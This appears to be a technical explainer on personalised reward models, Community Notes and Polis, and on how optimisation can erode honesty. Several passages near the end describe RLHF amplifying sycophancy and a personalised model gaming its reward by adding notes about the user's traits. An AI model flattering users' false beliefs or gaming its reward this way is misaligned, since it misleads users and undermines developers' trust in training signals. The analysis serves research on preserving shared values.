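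In the four-person example, someone with a weight of 3 on honesty picks the more honest of two otherwise equal responses 95% of the time. Over ten such comparisons, they have a 62% chance of picking the more honest response every time. If they do, a larger weight always fits better, so the estimate has no finite value. If 100 people with the same weight each make ten comparisons, the pooled estimate has a standard error of only about 0.15.

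Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of real people. Their method matched or beat the ordinary model in most of these tests. But they had removed from both the training and test data every pair on which two or fewer of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority. The results therefore don't show how well the method predicts choices on which nearly everyone agrees.

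### Personalization via Reward Factorization

Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF), by Shenfeld and colleagues, has the same form as a reward-feature model, with "base functions" in place of features. But Shenfeld and colleagues focus more on how to learn the functions and fit a new user's weights.

Shenfeld and colleagues start from a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses. Each cell is 1 if the user prefers the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. Singular value decomposition approximates this table as a sum of patterns, each made by multiplying one number per user by one number per pair. It ranks the patterns by how much of the table they explain, and the top ones provide initial values for the users' weights and the base functions. A neural network then learns to compute the base functions from the text, and joint fitting refines both the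 weights and the functions. When they started from random values instead, the results varied much more between training runs.

Shenfeld and colleagues' published procedure doesn't centre the table, so choices on which everyone agrees can influence the base functions, but the training data probably contained few such choices. For one dataset, a language model wrote responses in contrasting styles. For the other, they kept only controversial prompts from PRISM and rewrote responses to suit particular users. Simulated users supplied the preferences in both datasets.

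The number of base functions also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues used eight for the first dataset and six for PRISM, where adding more helped little with 40 answers per user. They suggest choosing the number by finding where extra patterns stop explaining much more of the table, which for PRISM was also about six.

A shared value can fall below such a cut-off if few pairs test it. Suppose the four people compare 100 pairs that differ only in formality, 100 that differ only in length and two that differ only in honesty. Leaving out formality raises the total penalty by about 44, leaving out length raises it by 12 and leaving out honesty raises it by 4. A developer who allows only two base functions gets the best fit by keeping formality and length, even though each person cares far more about honesty than about either.

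For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and chooses the weights λ that minimise

total penalty on the user's answers + (c/2) × (λ_1² + λ_2² + … + λ_J²),

where J is the number of base functions and c sets how strongly the second term pulls the weights towards zero. This solves the problem of weights that grow without limit. But if none of the user's answers involves a difference in honesty, the first term doesn't depend on the honesty weight, and the second is smallest when that weight is zero. The result is exactly zero however small c is.

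Learned base functions may not separate honesty so neatly. If one function combines honesty with clarity, a user who chooses clear responses will also get some weight on honesty. PReF's choice of questions also helps, because it targets the most uncertain weights, whether or not people differ on them. The questions would cover honesty if PReF had a base function for it.

### The test with 28 volunteers

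Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer saw 30 pairs of responses, and PReF fitted their weights to the first 15 choices. In each of the other 15 pairs, one response came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and the other was a revision of that response selected to suit the volunteer. Volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

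This study is one of the few tests of such a method on real people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The volunteers might also have preferred a revision selected for somebody else, which the study didn't test.

It also didn't measure honesty or safety. The base functions came from simulated users with opposite tastes in length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. Confidence is the closest of these to honesty, because a response can sound more confident by leaving out justified doubts. If a volunteer liked confident answers, PReF could have selected a revision that overstated its case, and this would have counted as a win.

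### Shrinkage towards zero or towards the average

Pulling an estimate towards a preset value is called shrinkage. It makes sense when data are scarce, but the preset value decides what happens to a shared value. A simple formula shows this:

estimate = n/(n + 10) × true weight + 10/(n + 10) × preset value.

Here n is the number of answers that bear on the feature, and the preset value counts as much as ten answers. The formula leaves out the random error in real answers.

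The first person in the example has a weight of 1 on formality and 3 on honesty. The population averages are 0 and 3. Suppose this person gives five answers that bear on formality and none that bear on honesty. Shrinkage towards zero gives weights of 0.33 and 0, so a false, formal answer scores higher than an honest, informal one. Shrinkage towards the average gives 0.33 and 3, so the honest answer scores higher. The table shows the predicted probability that this person prefers the honest answer. The true probability is 88%.

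| Answers on formality | Answers on honesty | Shrinkage towards zero | Shrinkage towards the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 42% | 94% |
| 50 | 0 | 30% | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 66% | 94% |

Shrinkage towards zero does worse after 50 answers about formality than after five, because the weight on formality approaches its true value while the weight on honesty stays at zero. With five answers about each feature, the honest answer wins with either preset value. Two answers about honesty would be enough to put it ahead of formality in the first row.

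The effect of setting a user's variable or weights to zero depends on the model's design. *VISTA* (2026), a method for inferring people's values from a few survey answers, uses an encoder like the one in VPL and pulls the user variable towards zero. Because the user variable is only one input to such a model, the model can still predict what a typical person would choose when the variable is zero. PReF, by contrast, predicts that a user whose weights are all zero is indifferent between all responses.

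The average is a poor preset value for people who differ sharply from it. In the earlier example with 1,000 users, the average weight on caution was 2.0, but it was −1.6 in the smaller group. After five answers about caution, the formula estimates the weight of a typical member of that group at +0.8, which has the wrong sign. The estimate becomes negative only after 13 answers. Shrinkage towards the average is safest for values that the developer has already checked across subgroups.

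### Learning a common starting point

The average doesn't have to be calculated separately. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which learns common starting weights that can be adapted quickly to anyone. Training splits each user's answers into a small set for adaptation and a larger set for testing. For each user, it adjusts the common weights slightly to fit the small set and measures the error on the larger one. It then changes the common weights and the base functions to reduce that error across users. A new user starts with the common weights and gets the same kind of small adjustment.

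If a user's answers contain no evidence about a base function, its weight stays at the starting value instead of going to zero. The fitted model can therefore keep a shared value, as long as it learned that value from the training data. But Cai and colleagues used only two base functions, so each must combine many properties, and answers about formality could change how much honesty counts.

They tested the method on 1,287 PRISM participants, half of whom they kept out of training:

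| Method | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.4% |
| LoRe, which learns each user's weights separately | 63.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling with a newer embedding model | 65.3% |

Most of the competing methods used the older embedding model, so the fairest comparison uses it too. With that model, Cai and colleagues' method was 64.9% accurate on new users, compared with 64.4% for a single model for everyone. The common starting point clearly helps compared with learning from scratch. When Cai and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell to 63.1%, below the single model.

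They also gave extra weight in training to users whose choices the model still predicted badly after adaptation. This raised accuracy for the worst-predicted 10% of new users from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is still worse than guessing. The extra weight could also weaken a widely shared value if the hardest users to predict are those who reject it or who answer carelessly. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly enforce safety constraints. They measured only how well the method predicted choices, not what a language model would write if developers optimised it for these rewards.

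### How far to trust one person's answers

The formula with ten imaginary answers shrinks every feature's weight equally. Statisticians often estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data instead, which is called empirical Bayes. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this approach to how people use rating scales.

PRISM participants rated responses from 0 to 100. Some gave high ratings to almost everything, and some used more of the scale than others. PEBS leaves the shared reward model unchanged and converts its score into a predicted rating for each person:

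rating = slope × score + offset.

It first fits the slope and offset to one person's ratings, then moves each of them towards the population average. The share of the person's own estimate that it keeps is

τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the between-person variance and V is the variance of the person's estimate due to limited data. People with few ratings have a large V, so their estimates move closer to the average.

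On 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.58%, compared with a common fit that uses one slope and offset for everyone. Personal fits without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%. They needed 20 ratings per person to match the common fit, whereas PEBS did better than the common fit with five or more. With about three ratings, PEBS did worse, so Raj recommends waiting until a person has given five.

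Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Shrinking these alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking the slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. An offset adds the same amount to all of one person's ratings, so it doesn't change which of two responses they prefer, and neither does a positive slope. PEBS therefore correctly predicted 68.34% of pairwise choices, the same as the common fit. For the same reason, it can't put formality ahead of honesty if the shared model ranks them correctly. A negative slope would reverse every preference, but only one participant had one.

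PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of participants and worsened them for 28.1%. Raj warns that it may pull people from underrepresented groups too far towards the average if they have given few ratings, and recommends checking the results for these groups where unusual views matter.

The same formula could set the shrinkage for weights on features. In the example with 1,000 users, the between-person variance is 0.25 for honesty and 1.69 for caution. If V is 1 for both, a user keeps 20% of their own estimate for honesty and 63% for caution. For a typical member of the smaller group, whose own estimate for caution is −1.6, the shrunken estimate is −0.26, which has the right sign.

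Between-person variance has a legitimate use here, because it determines how far the estimate of a person's weight can move from the average. The same formula is dangerous if it uses a preset value of zero in place of the average. An honesty weight of 2 would then shrink to 0.4, and if everyone had exactly the same weight, it would shrink to zero no matter how many answers they gave.

### Starting from several typical users

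A single average can't represent a population with two opposed groups. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, start each new user from a mixture of several typical patterns learned from earlier users. They tested this on simulated students, who each asked a tutoring system 24 questions and, for each question, chose between two answers in different teaching styles. Regret measures how much worse the displayed answers were than the student's favourite. The method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that came from showing random styles.

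The test covered only teaching styles, but the idea would also help with caution. Suppose the model is given two groups of users: 90% have a weight of 2.4 on caution, and 10% have a weight of −1.6. If a new user chooses against caution once, the probability that they belong to the smaller group rises from 10% to 53%. After a second such choice, it is 92%. With a single average as the preset value, the formula needed 13 answers to get the sign right. Both groups have the same average weight on honesty, so these answers don't change the estimate for honesty.

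Developers can also check how much a user's answers have revealed by inferring a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate, as Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *The Missing Coefficients*. In simulations that followed the method's own assumptions, ranges meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. If a user's answers don't narrow the range for honesty, the developer can tell that the weight still comes from the preset value.

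### When the model ignores the individual

Relying too much on the population causes the opposite failure, in which every user gets the same predictions. Kim and Kim, who found this in VPL, call it posterior collapse and suggest two causes. First, people's answers are noisy and hard to compress into a short list of numbers, so the user variable is unreliable early in training and the reward model learns to ignore it. Second, the reward model also sees the full prompt and response, which can be enough to predict many choices without the user variable.

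A collapsed model can still keep shared values, since it predicts what people in general would choose. In the four-person example, it would give everyone a weight of 3 on honesty and 0 on formality and length. The honesty weight would be correct, but the model would predict a 50% chance that the first person prefers a formal answer to an otherwise equal informal one, when the true chance is 73%.

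Kim and Kim's remedy creates an imaginary opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices, and trains the encoder to give the two opposite user variables. If the user chose honest responses over false ones, the imaginary opposite prefers the false ones. The encoder could then learn to treat honesty as a taste that varies from person to person. Giving the encoder only comparisons about taste, as in the full Pets data, would avoid this.

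To detect collapse, *VISTA* compares predictions made with each person's own user variable against predictions made with someone else's. If swapping the variables makes no difference, the model is ignoring the individual. But a model that kept only the individual parts of people's weights would pass this test, so developers still need to test it on pairs of responses that differ in honesty.

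## Modelling what people share as a separate term

Most of the corrections so far keep the average and let each person depart from it. A reward model can have this structure from the start, with one term for everybody and another for each person:

r_h(A) = g(A) + p_h(A).

Here g(A) is the common reward for response A, and p_h(A) is the amount person h adds to it or subtracts from it. If both are sums of weights times features, g uses the shared part of each weight and p_h uses the individual part. The shared weight on honesty is then part of g, so honesty counts even if nobody disagrees about it. But people's choices depend only on the total, g(A) + p_h(A), so the developer has to decide how to divide it between the two terms.

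### Dividing the reward

Suppose we add one point to the common reward for every honest response and subtract one point from everyone's personal reward for it. Each person's total reward stays the same, and so do the predicted choices, so we can't determine which division is right from any amount of data.

The simplest rule is that the personal terms must average to zero, so the common reward is the average person's reward. We still have to choose how much each group counts toward that average. In the earlier example, with 900 users in one group and 100 in another, the average weight on caution was 2.0, but it falls to 0.4 if the two groups count equally. The average weight on honesty is 2.0 either way, because both groups value it equally. A large change after reweighting is therefore a sign that people don't share the value.

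Many models have no such rule and only penalise large weights, which also settles the division. Suppose the four people from the earlier example have answered enough questions to establish that each has a weight of 3 on honesty. Training can reach 3 with any mixture of a common weight m and personal weights u, so it picks the mixture with the smallest penalty:

a × m² + b × (u_1² + u_2² + u_3² + u_4²).

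If a and b are equal, the common weight is 2.4 and each personal weight is 0.6. The common weight is larger because one common weight incurs a smaller penalty than the four personal ones it replaces. With more people, the common weight gets closer to 3.

If a is five times as large as b, the common weight falls to 1.33. If the developer also counts the penalty on m once for every person, it falls to 0.5 however many people there are. Existing users are unaffected, because their personal weights of 2.5 make up the difference. But a new user has only the common weight, so the model gives them a 62% chance of preferring an honest answer to an otherwise equal false one, though the true figure is 95%. To fix this, the developer can average the personal weights after training and move that average into the common weight.

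### Training with and without the user's identity

Li and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Their model represents each user by a list of numbers, e_0 + o_h, where e_0 is the same for everyone and o_h is a personal offset. They suggest that e_0 can capture what users share on topics such as factuality and safety. In one version of the model, multiplying this list by the representation of a response gives exactly a common reward plus a personal one. In their experiments, they instead placed the list in front of the text as an extra input, so the common and personal parts can interact.

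The training loss has two terms:

loss = α × (penalty using e_0 + o_h) + (1 − α) × (penalty using e_0 alone).

The second term uses the same comparisons but leaves out who made them. With α = 1 this term disappears, and the model never has to predict a choice from e_0 alone, so preferences that everyone shares could end up in the offsets.

Li and colleagues trained on 23,292 comparisons of Reddit summaries from the ten most active annotators in the TL;DR data. They tested the models on new comparisons by the same ten people and by annotators the models had never seen, for whom only e_0 was available:

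| Reward model | Same ten annotators | Unseen annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same for everyone | 60.3% | 59.2% |
| Personal offsets, α = 1 | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| Personal offsets, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 60.7% |

Without the second term, the personalised model did worse than the ordinary one, even for the people it was trained on. With the term, it did slightly better for both those people and unseen annotators. This is good evidence that the common part needs its own training signal, though we can learn little about honesty or safety from preferences about summaries. In a variant that described each user as a mixture of five typical users, the second term made almost no difference for unseen annotators.

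### Community Notes

The best-known system with a separate term for what people share selects fact-checks. On X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if it appeals to people who usually disagree. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems.

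The original model, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe, predicts user u's rating of note n as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The global average is μ, the rater term i_u measures how generous the rater is, and the note term i_n measures how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n are each a single number. If they have the same sign, the rater likes the note more than the other terms predict. The model learns these factors from patterns of agreement, without any information about people's politics, but in practice they mostly correspond to political orientation.

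Film recommendation systems use similar models to predict what each person will like. X uses only the part of the prediction that is common to all readers. It displays a note if the note term is at least 0.40, whatever the note's factor predicts for particular readers.

Training penalises large values, and in 2022 the penalty was 0.15 on μ, i_u and i_n but only 0.03 on the factors. Wojcik and colleagues wanted the factors to explain as much of the ratings as possible before the note term explained the rest. They considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one.

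To see the effect in a small example, suppose every rater has a viewpoint of either −1 or +1, and μ + i_u = 0.3 for everyone. Six people rate each of four notes. We hold the raters' values fixed and count the penalties once per rating, as in *Gaming Consensus*'s version of the loss (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

| Note | Ratings from viewpoint −1 | Ratings from viewpoint +1 | Average rating | Note term | Note factor |
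|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Second | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Fourth | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

X would display the first two notes. The fourth has a perfect average rating but the lowest note term. Nobody with a viewpoint of −1 rated it, so we can't tell from the ratings whether everyone would find it helpful or only one side would. Explaining the ratings with the factor incurs a smaller penalty than explaining them with the note term, so the model attributes most of the support to the factor. If we swapped the two penalties, the note term would be 0.57 and X would display the fourth note.

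The note term also differs from the average person's opinion. Suppose three quarters of the third note's raters had a viewpoint of +1, and each side rated it as before. The average rating would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, but the note term would still be 0.17. If X centred the personal terms on the average rater, the common part would be 0.42, high enough for X to display the note. Because X measures the common part at a viewpoint of zero, a one-sided note gains almost nothing from more supporters.

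This makes the position of zero important. If we moved it, the note terms would change but the predicted ratings wouldn't. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes a known average viewpoint when it proves that the model can recover the note terms from enough honest ratings.

The same caution would carry over to a reward model that uses these penalties. If only one group of users compared honest answers with false ones, the model would treat honesty mostly as that group's taste. A heavy penalty on the common term makes sense while a developer is testing whether people share a value, because imposing one group's preference on everyone is the worse mistake at that stage. Once the subgroup checks show that people share the value, the common term should have the lighter penalty.

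Some evidence suggests that X's approach works for its own purpose. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen this way were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. Notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful reduced agreement by 22%. Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose among algorithms, so the 41% may overstate the chosen algorithm's effect. In a second survey, the reduction for notes chosen this way was 26%. The system is also selective. In January 2025, about 60% of the 127 million ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of notes had reached that status.

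### Manufactured agreement

A common term based on agreement between opposing groups is only as reliable as the evidence that the groups are real. On Community Notes, a rater's viewpoint factor comes entirely from past ratings, so coordinated accounts can make themselves look like people who usually disagree. Using historical data, Selvam and colleagues estimated that such accounts could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the display threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. None of the notes that X had classed as unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few.

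These figures are for the core model alone. X has other safeguards, such as looking for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. Several members of the research team work on Community Notes, and X has since added another check. X asks a sample of contributors to rate a note, and organisers can't easily get their own accounts into that sample. X then recalculates the score from the sample's ratings alone, and doesn't display the note if the new score differs too much from the original.

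*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reached a gloomier conclusion from simulations. Polarised but honest raters could prevent most helpful notes from appearing. Even when honest raters were not polarised, the system failed if 20% of all raters were hostile.

Part of the problem is that once the model has allowed for viewpoint, it gives every rater the same influence on the note term. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add that new raters start with a viewpoint near zero, so they look like the neutral judges whose ratings matter most. Their remedy multiplies the note term by a number for each rater:

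rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n.

A rater whose ratings are unrelated to general helpfulness gets a ρ near zero and hardly affects the note term. On widely rated notes, this model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and simulated attacks changed its scores much less than the standard model's.

A reward model could use the same multiplier to represent that some people care more than others about everything in the common term. But ρ is highest for raters who fit the agreement the model has already found, so someone who sincerely rejects a supposedly shared value could look like a careless rater and lose influence over whether it counts as shared.

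### Pressure to conform

People may also agree because they benefit from it. In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring raters on whether their ratings matched each note's eventual status, and contributors needed a high enough score to write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
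| Correlation between ratings and viewpoint match (1,202 users active in both periods) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Typical squared error when predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Minority raters also moved away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. These patterns suggest that people in the minority hid their disagreement or avoided topics where it would show. The study can't rule out other causes, partly because X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time.

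In the researchers' model of this behaviour, a rater reports a mixture of their own view and the expected consensus. In the earlier example, the smaller group's average weight on caution was −1.6 and the average over all users was 2.0. If everyone reports an equal mixture of their own weight and that overall average, the smaller group's average appears to be +0.2. About 95% of users then seem to like caution, when the true figure is 90%. The subgroup check, which revealed the disagreement before, no longer shows a group that wants the opposite. A developer who pays or selects annotators for agreeing with the majority could produce the same false agreement, and no way of dividing the reward would correct it.

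Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead. Their method gives more influence to people whose ratings the model can predict from their own viewpoint and habits, even if they disagree with the majority. This reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%. Goyal and colleagues object to equating consistency with quality, because someone who always votes for their own side is predictable but provides no information about how helpful a note is. The lower error doesn't resolve this objection, since a model can predict partisan votes accurately and still misjudge the notes.

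A simpler option in preference learning is to pay annotators the same whatever they choose. Developers can check for carelessness by repeating some questions, without rewarding anyone for matching the majority.

### Polis

Polis, an open-source tool for large public consultations, separates differences from agreement in another way. Participants write short comments and vote on other people's by agreeing, disagreeing or passing. Taiwan has used it to debate rules for Uber and Airbnb.

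Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain how Polis maps opinion. The votes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment, where agreement is +1, disagreement −1 and a pass 0. Polis fills the gaps in each column with that comment's average vote, subtracts the average from the whole column, and applies principal component analysis. It uses the top two components to place participants on the map, then sorts them into two to five opinion groups. A comment everyone agrees on has no effect on the map, so the map is unsuitable for finding common ground.

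Polis therefore has a separate measure, called group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability of agreeing with a comment as

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote),

and multiplies the results for all the groups. Suppose one group has 90 people, another has 10, and everyone votes on two comments:

| Comment | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
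|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 0.66 |
| Second | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.08 |

The second comment has more support overall, but the first is much closer to a shared view. *Opinion Groups*, part of the documentation from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, recommends this measure for finding common ground. Like Community Notes, Polis uses disagreement to identify whose agreement would be informative, then measures that agreement separately.

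The measure depends on how people are grouped, and according to the documentation there is no single right way to do this. With at most five groups, a small minority may be absorbed into a larger one, where its objections hardly affect the product. Votes also don't measure how strongly people feel, so a high score is evidence that people share a view but not that it matters to them.

Polis also takes agreement into account when it chooses which comment to show next. It gives priority to comments that help to place people on the map, but multiplies that priority by the share of people who agree. A well-supported comment can therefore still come up even if it reveals nothing about how people differ.

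### What comparisons cannot identify

Community Notes and Polis record which votes came from the same account. But many preference datasets contain only anonymous choices between two responses, and it's impossible to determine from these how much of the reward is shared and how much is personal.

Suppose 58% of choices favour a formal answer over an informal one. In one possible population, 20% of people have a weight of 2 on formality and the rest are indifferent and choose at random. In another, 60% have a weight of 2 and 40% have a weight of −2, so some people want the opposite of what others want. The two populations would produce matching percentages however much the answers differed in formality. The average weight is 0.4 in both, but the between-person variance is 0.64 in the first and 3.84 in the second.

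*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes this point in general. When people must choose one response, anonymous choices can't separate lasting differences between people from forced choices by those with no preference. A better estimation method doesn't help, because the necessary information isn't in the data. Asking the same person more than once does help:

| | 20% like formality, the rest are indifferent | 60% like formality, 40% dislike it |
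|---|---|---|
| Choose the formal answer | 58% | 58% |
| Give the same answer when asked twice | 56% | 79% |
| Rank a moderately formal answer between a formal and an informal one | 42% | 77% |

The last row assumes equal steps in formality and people who rank by repeatedly picking the best remaining answer. A ranking of three responses contains several comparisons by one person, so it also shows whether individuals are consistent. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, which requires rankings of three or more responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues for collecting richer feedback, such as a third option besides A and B. These limits are less severe when a developer knows who made each choice and has many choices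 from each person, as in the data that Li and colleagues used.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also shows that anonymous preferences do not determine the average reward. If 60% of people choose response A over B, everyone might prefer A by 0.41 points, or half might prefer A by 4 points and half prefer B by 1.28, which gives A an average lead of 1.36. A model trained without user identities will give A a lead of 0.41 in both cases. The term in Li and colleagues' loss that ignores identity has the same limitation, so e_0 alone summarises pooled choices and may differ from the average of people's rewards. A developer who fits a separate weight for each person on each feature can instead average those weights directly.

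Anonymous data are more informative about values that nearly everyone holds. If 95% of choices favour honest answers over otherwise equal false ones, at most 10% of people can be indifferent to honesty or opposed to it. Such people would choose the false answer at least half the time, so if they made up more than 10%, false answers would win more than 5% of choices. The developer needs repeated answers from identifiable people to find out whether this group exists, and whether its members dislike honesty or missed the falsehoods.

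## Protecting shared values when the model is optimised

A chatbot trained on a reward that gives honesty no weight can still be honest. Developers usually train a language model to follow instructions and avoid harm before they personalise it, so it already tends to answer honestly. The strongest defence of variance-based methods is that this reference model already reflects the shared values and training keeps the finished model close to it, so the personal reward only has to describe how one user differs from the rest.

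### What the reference model preserves

The formula for an optimised model can also be written with a penalty strength, which sets how heavily training penalises moving away from the reference model. *EXACT* (2026), a method for personalising text as a model writes it, derives it in this form:

new probability = reference probability × e^(reward / penalty strength) / Z.

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The penalty strength is 1/β in the earlier notation, so a weak penalty means strong optimisation. When we compare two responses, Z cancels:

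new odds = reference odds × e^(difference in reward / penalty strength).

Suppose the reference model prefers an honest answer to a false one by 9 to 1, and the two are equally formal and long. A reward with only the individual part scores them equally, so the exponent is zero. The odds then stay at 9 to 1 however strong the optimisation is, so the defence is right for pairs like this.

It is right for every pair in one case, when a developer first optimises a model for the shared part of the reward, then uses the result as the reference model for a second round on the individual part alone. The exponents add, so if the penalty strength is the same in both rounds, the final model is identical to one optimised for the full reward. In the four-person example with a penalty strength of 1, a model that starts with even odds favours the honest answer 20 to 1 after the first round. If the false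 answer is more formal, the first person's taste for formality lowers this to 7.4 to 1 in the second round, the same odds that the full lead of two points gives in a single round.

Research on forgetting also supports the defence. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes this advantage to training on the model's own current responses rather than to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In a street navigation task described by Lambert, models were trained with directions such as "north" and tested with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new directions from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%.

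The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that many different models would solve the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original. This tendency helps preserve honesty when honest and false answers earn the same reward, but it is much less reassuring when the false answer earns more.

### When the reward favours the false answer

The first person in the example likes formality, so a reward with only the individual part puts a false, formal answer one point ahead of an honest, informal one. If the reference model prefers the honest answer by 9 to 1, the finished model gives it with these probabilities:

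| Penalty strength | Individual part only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 96% |
| 1 | 77% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | over 99.9% |

With only the individual part, the two answers are equally likely at a penalty strength of about 0.46, which is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of 9. The defence therefore works only under weak optimisation, when the penalty is stronger than this. Even a reference model that preferred the honest answer by 99 to 1 would only lower the break-even point to 0.22.

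We can't tell from a published penalty strength which side of this line a system is on, because reward models use different scales. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty strength. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems as of 2026 still use a penalty of this kind, but a penalty that keeps training stable may be far too weak to protect honesty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which concerns questions about videos rather than human preferences, training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a strength of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. A weak penalty doesn't always allow the full damage, because training may stop long before it reaches the optimum in the formula.

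Some developers also replace the reference model with the latest version of the model during training. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), if each round reaches its optimum, several rounds have the same result as keeping the original reference model and dividing the penalty strength by the number of rounds. With a penalty strength of 1, the probability of the honest answer would fall from 77% after the first round to 55%, 31% and 14% after the next three. Replacing the reference model gave better summaries than keeping it fixed in that study, but a developer who does this can't count on keeping the original model's honesty.

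Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, has no penalty. If the false answer has the higher reward, the method returns the honest answer only when all N responses are honest. If the reference model favours the honest answer 9 to 1, this happens 66% of the time with four samples and 19% with 16. The size of the false answer's lead makes no difference, so a lead of a hundredth of a point does as much harm as a lead of a whole point.

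### Rare responses with high rewards

The defence is weaker than the two-answer example suggests because real models choose among a huge number of responses. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that weak optimisation makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less likely if they have a lower one. Under strong optimisation, a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh the average.

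For example, suppose 90% of the reference model's answers are honest and have a reward of 0. Another 9% are false and have a reward of −1, and the last 1% are false but very appealing, with a reward of 2. False answers have the lower average reward, and at a penalty strength of 2 their share falls from 10% to 8%. At a penalty strength of 0.25, their share rises to 97%, nearly all of it from the appealing 1%. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that the reward was safe. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as the penalty strength approaches zero, the model gives only the highest-reward responses among those the reference model could produce. The reference model can then exclude only answers to which it gives zero probability.

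Shapira and colleagues also tested their prediction on real reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on these prompts as N grew, and less common on the others. The experiment confirms that optimisation can override what a language model would otherwise have said, but it used ordinary reward models, so it doesn't measure how often variance-based methods favour false answers.

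Personal rewards can go wrong in the same way. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model optimised for a personalised Bradley-Terry reward learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits. This raised the reward considerably but improved the answers little.

### Dividing out the reference model

One personalisation method removes the reference model's influence on purpose. Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, fine-tune a small add-on for each user and then compare the personal model with the base model as they generate each word or part of a word, called a token. Their method, CoPe, picks the token with the highest

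log(personal probability) − α × log(base probability).

The second term lowers the score of text the base model was already likely to produce, to bring out what is distinctive about the user. With α = 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. If the personal model came from the formula above, this ratio depends only on the personal reward, and the reference model's tendency towards honesty cancels out.

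For simplicity, this example treats each whole answer as a single token. The base model gives the honest answer a probability of 90% and the false one 10%, while the personal model gives them 77% and 23%. The honest answer is more likely under both models. But the false answer's probability is more than twice as high in the personal model as in the base model, and the honest answer's is lower, so CoPe picks the false answer for any α above about 0.54.

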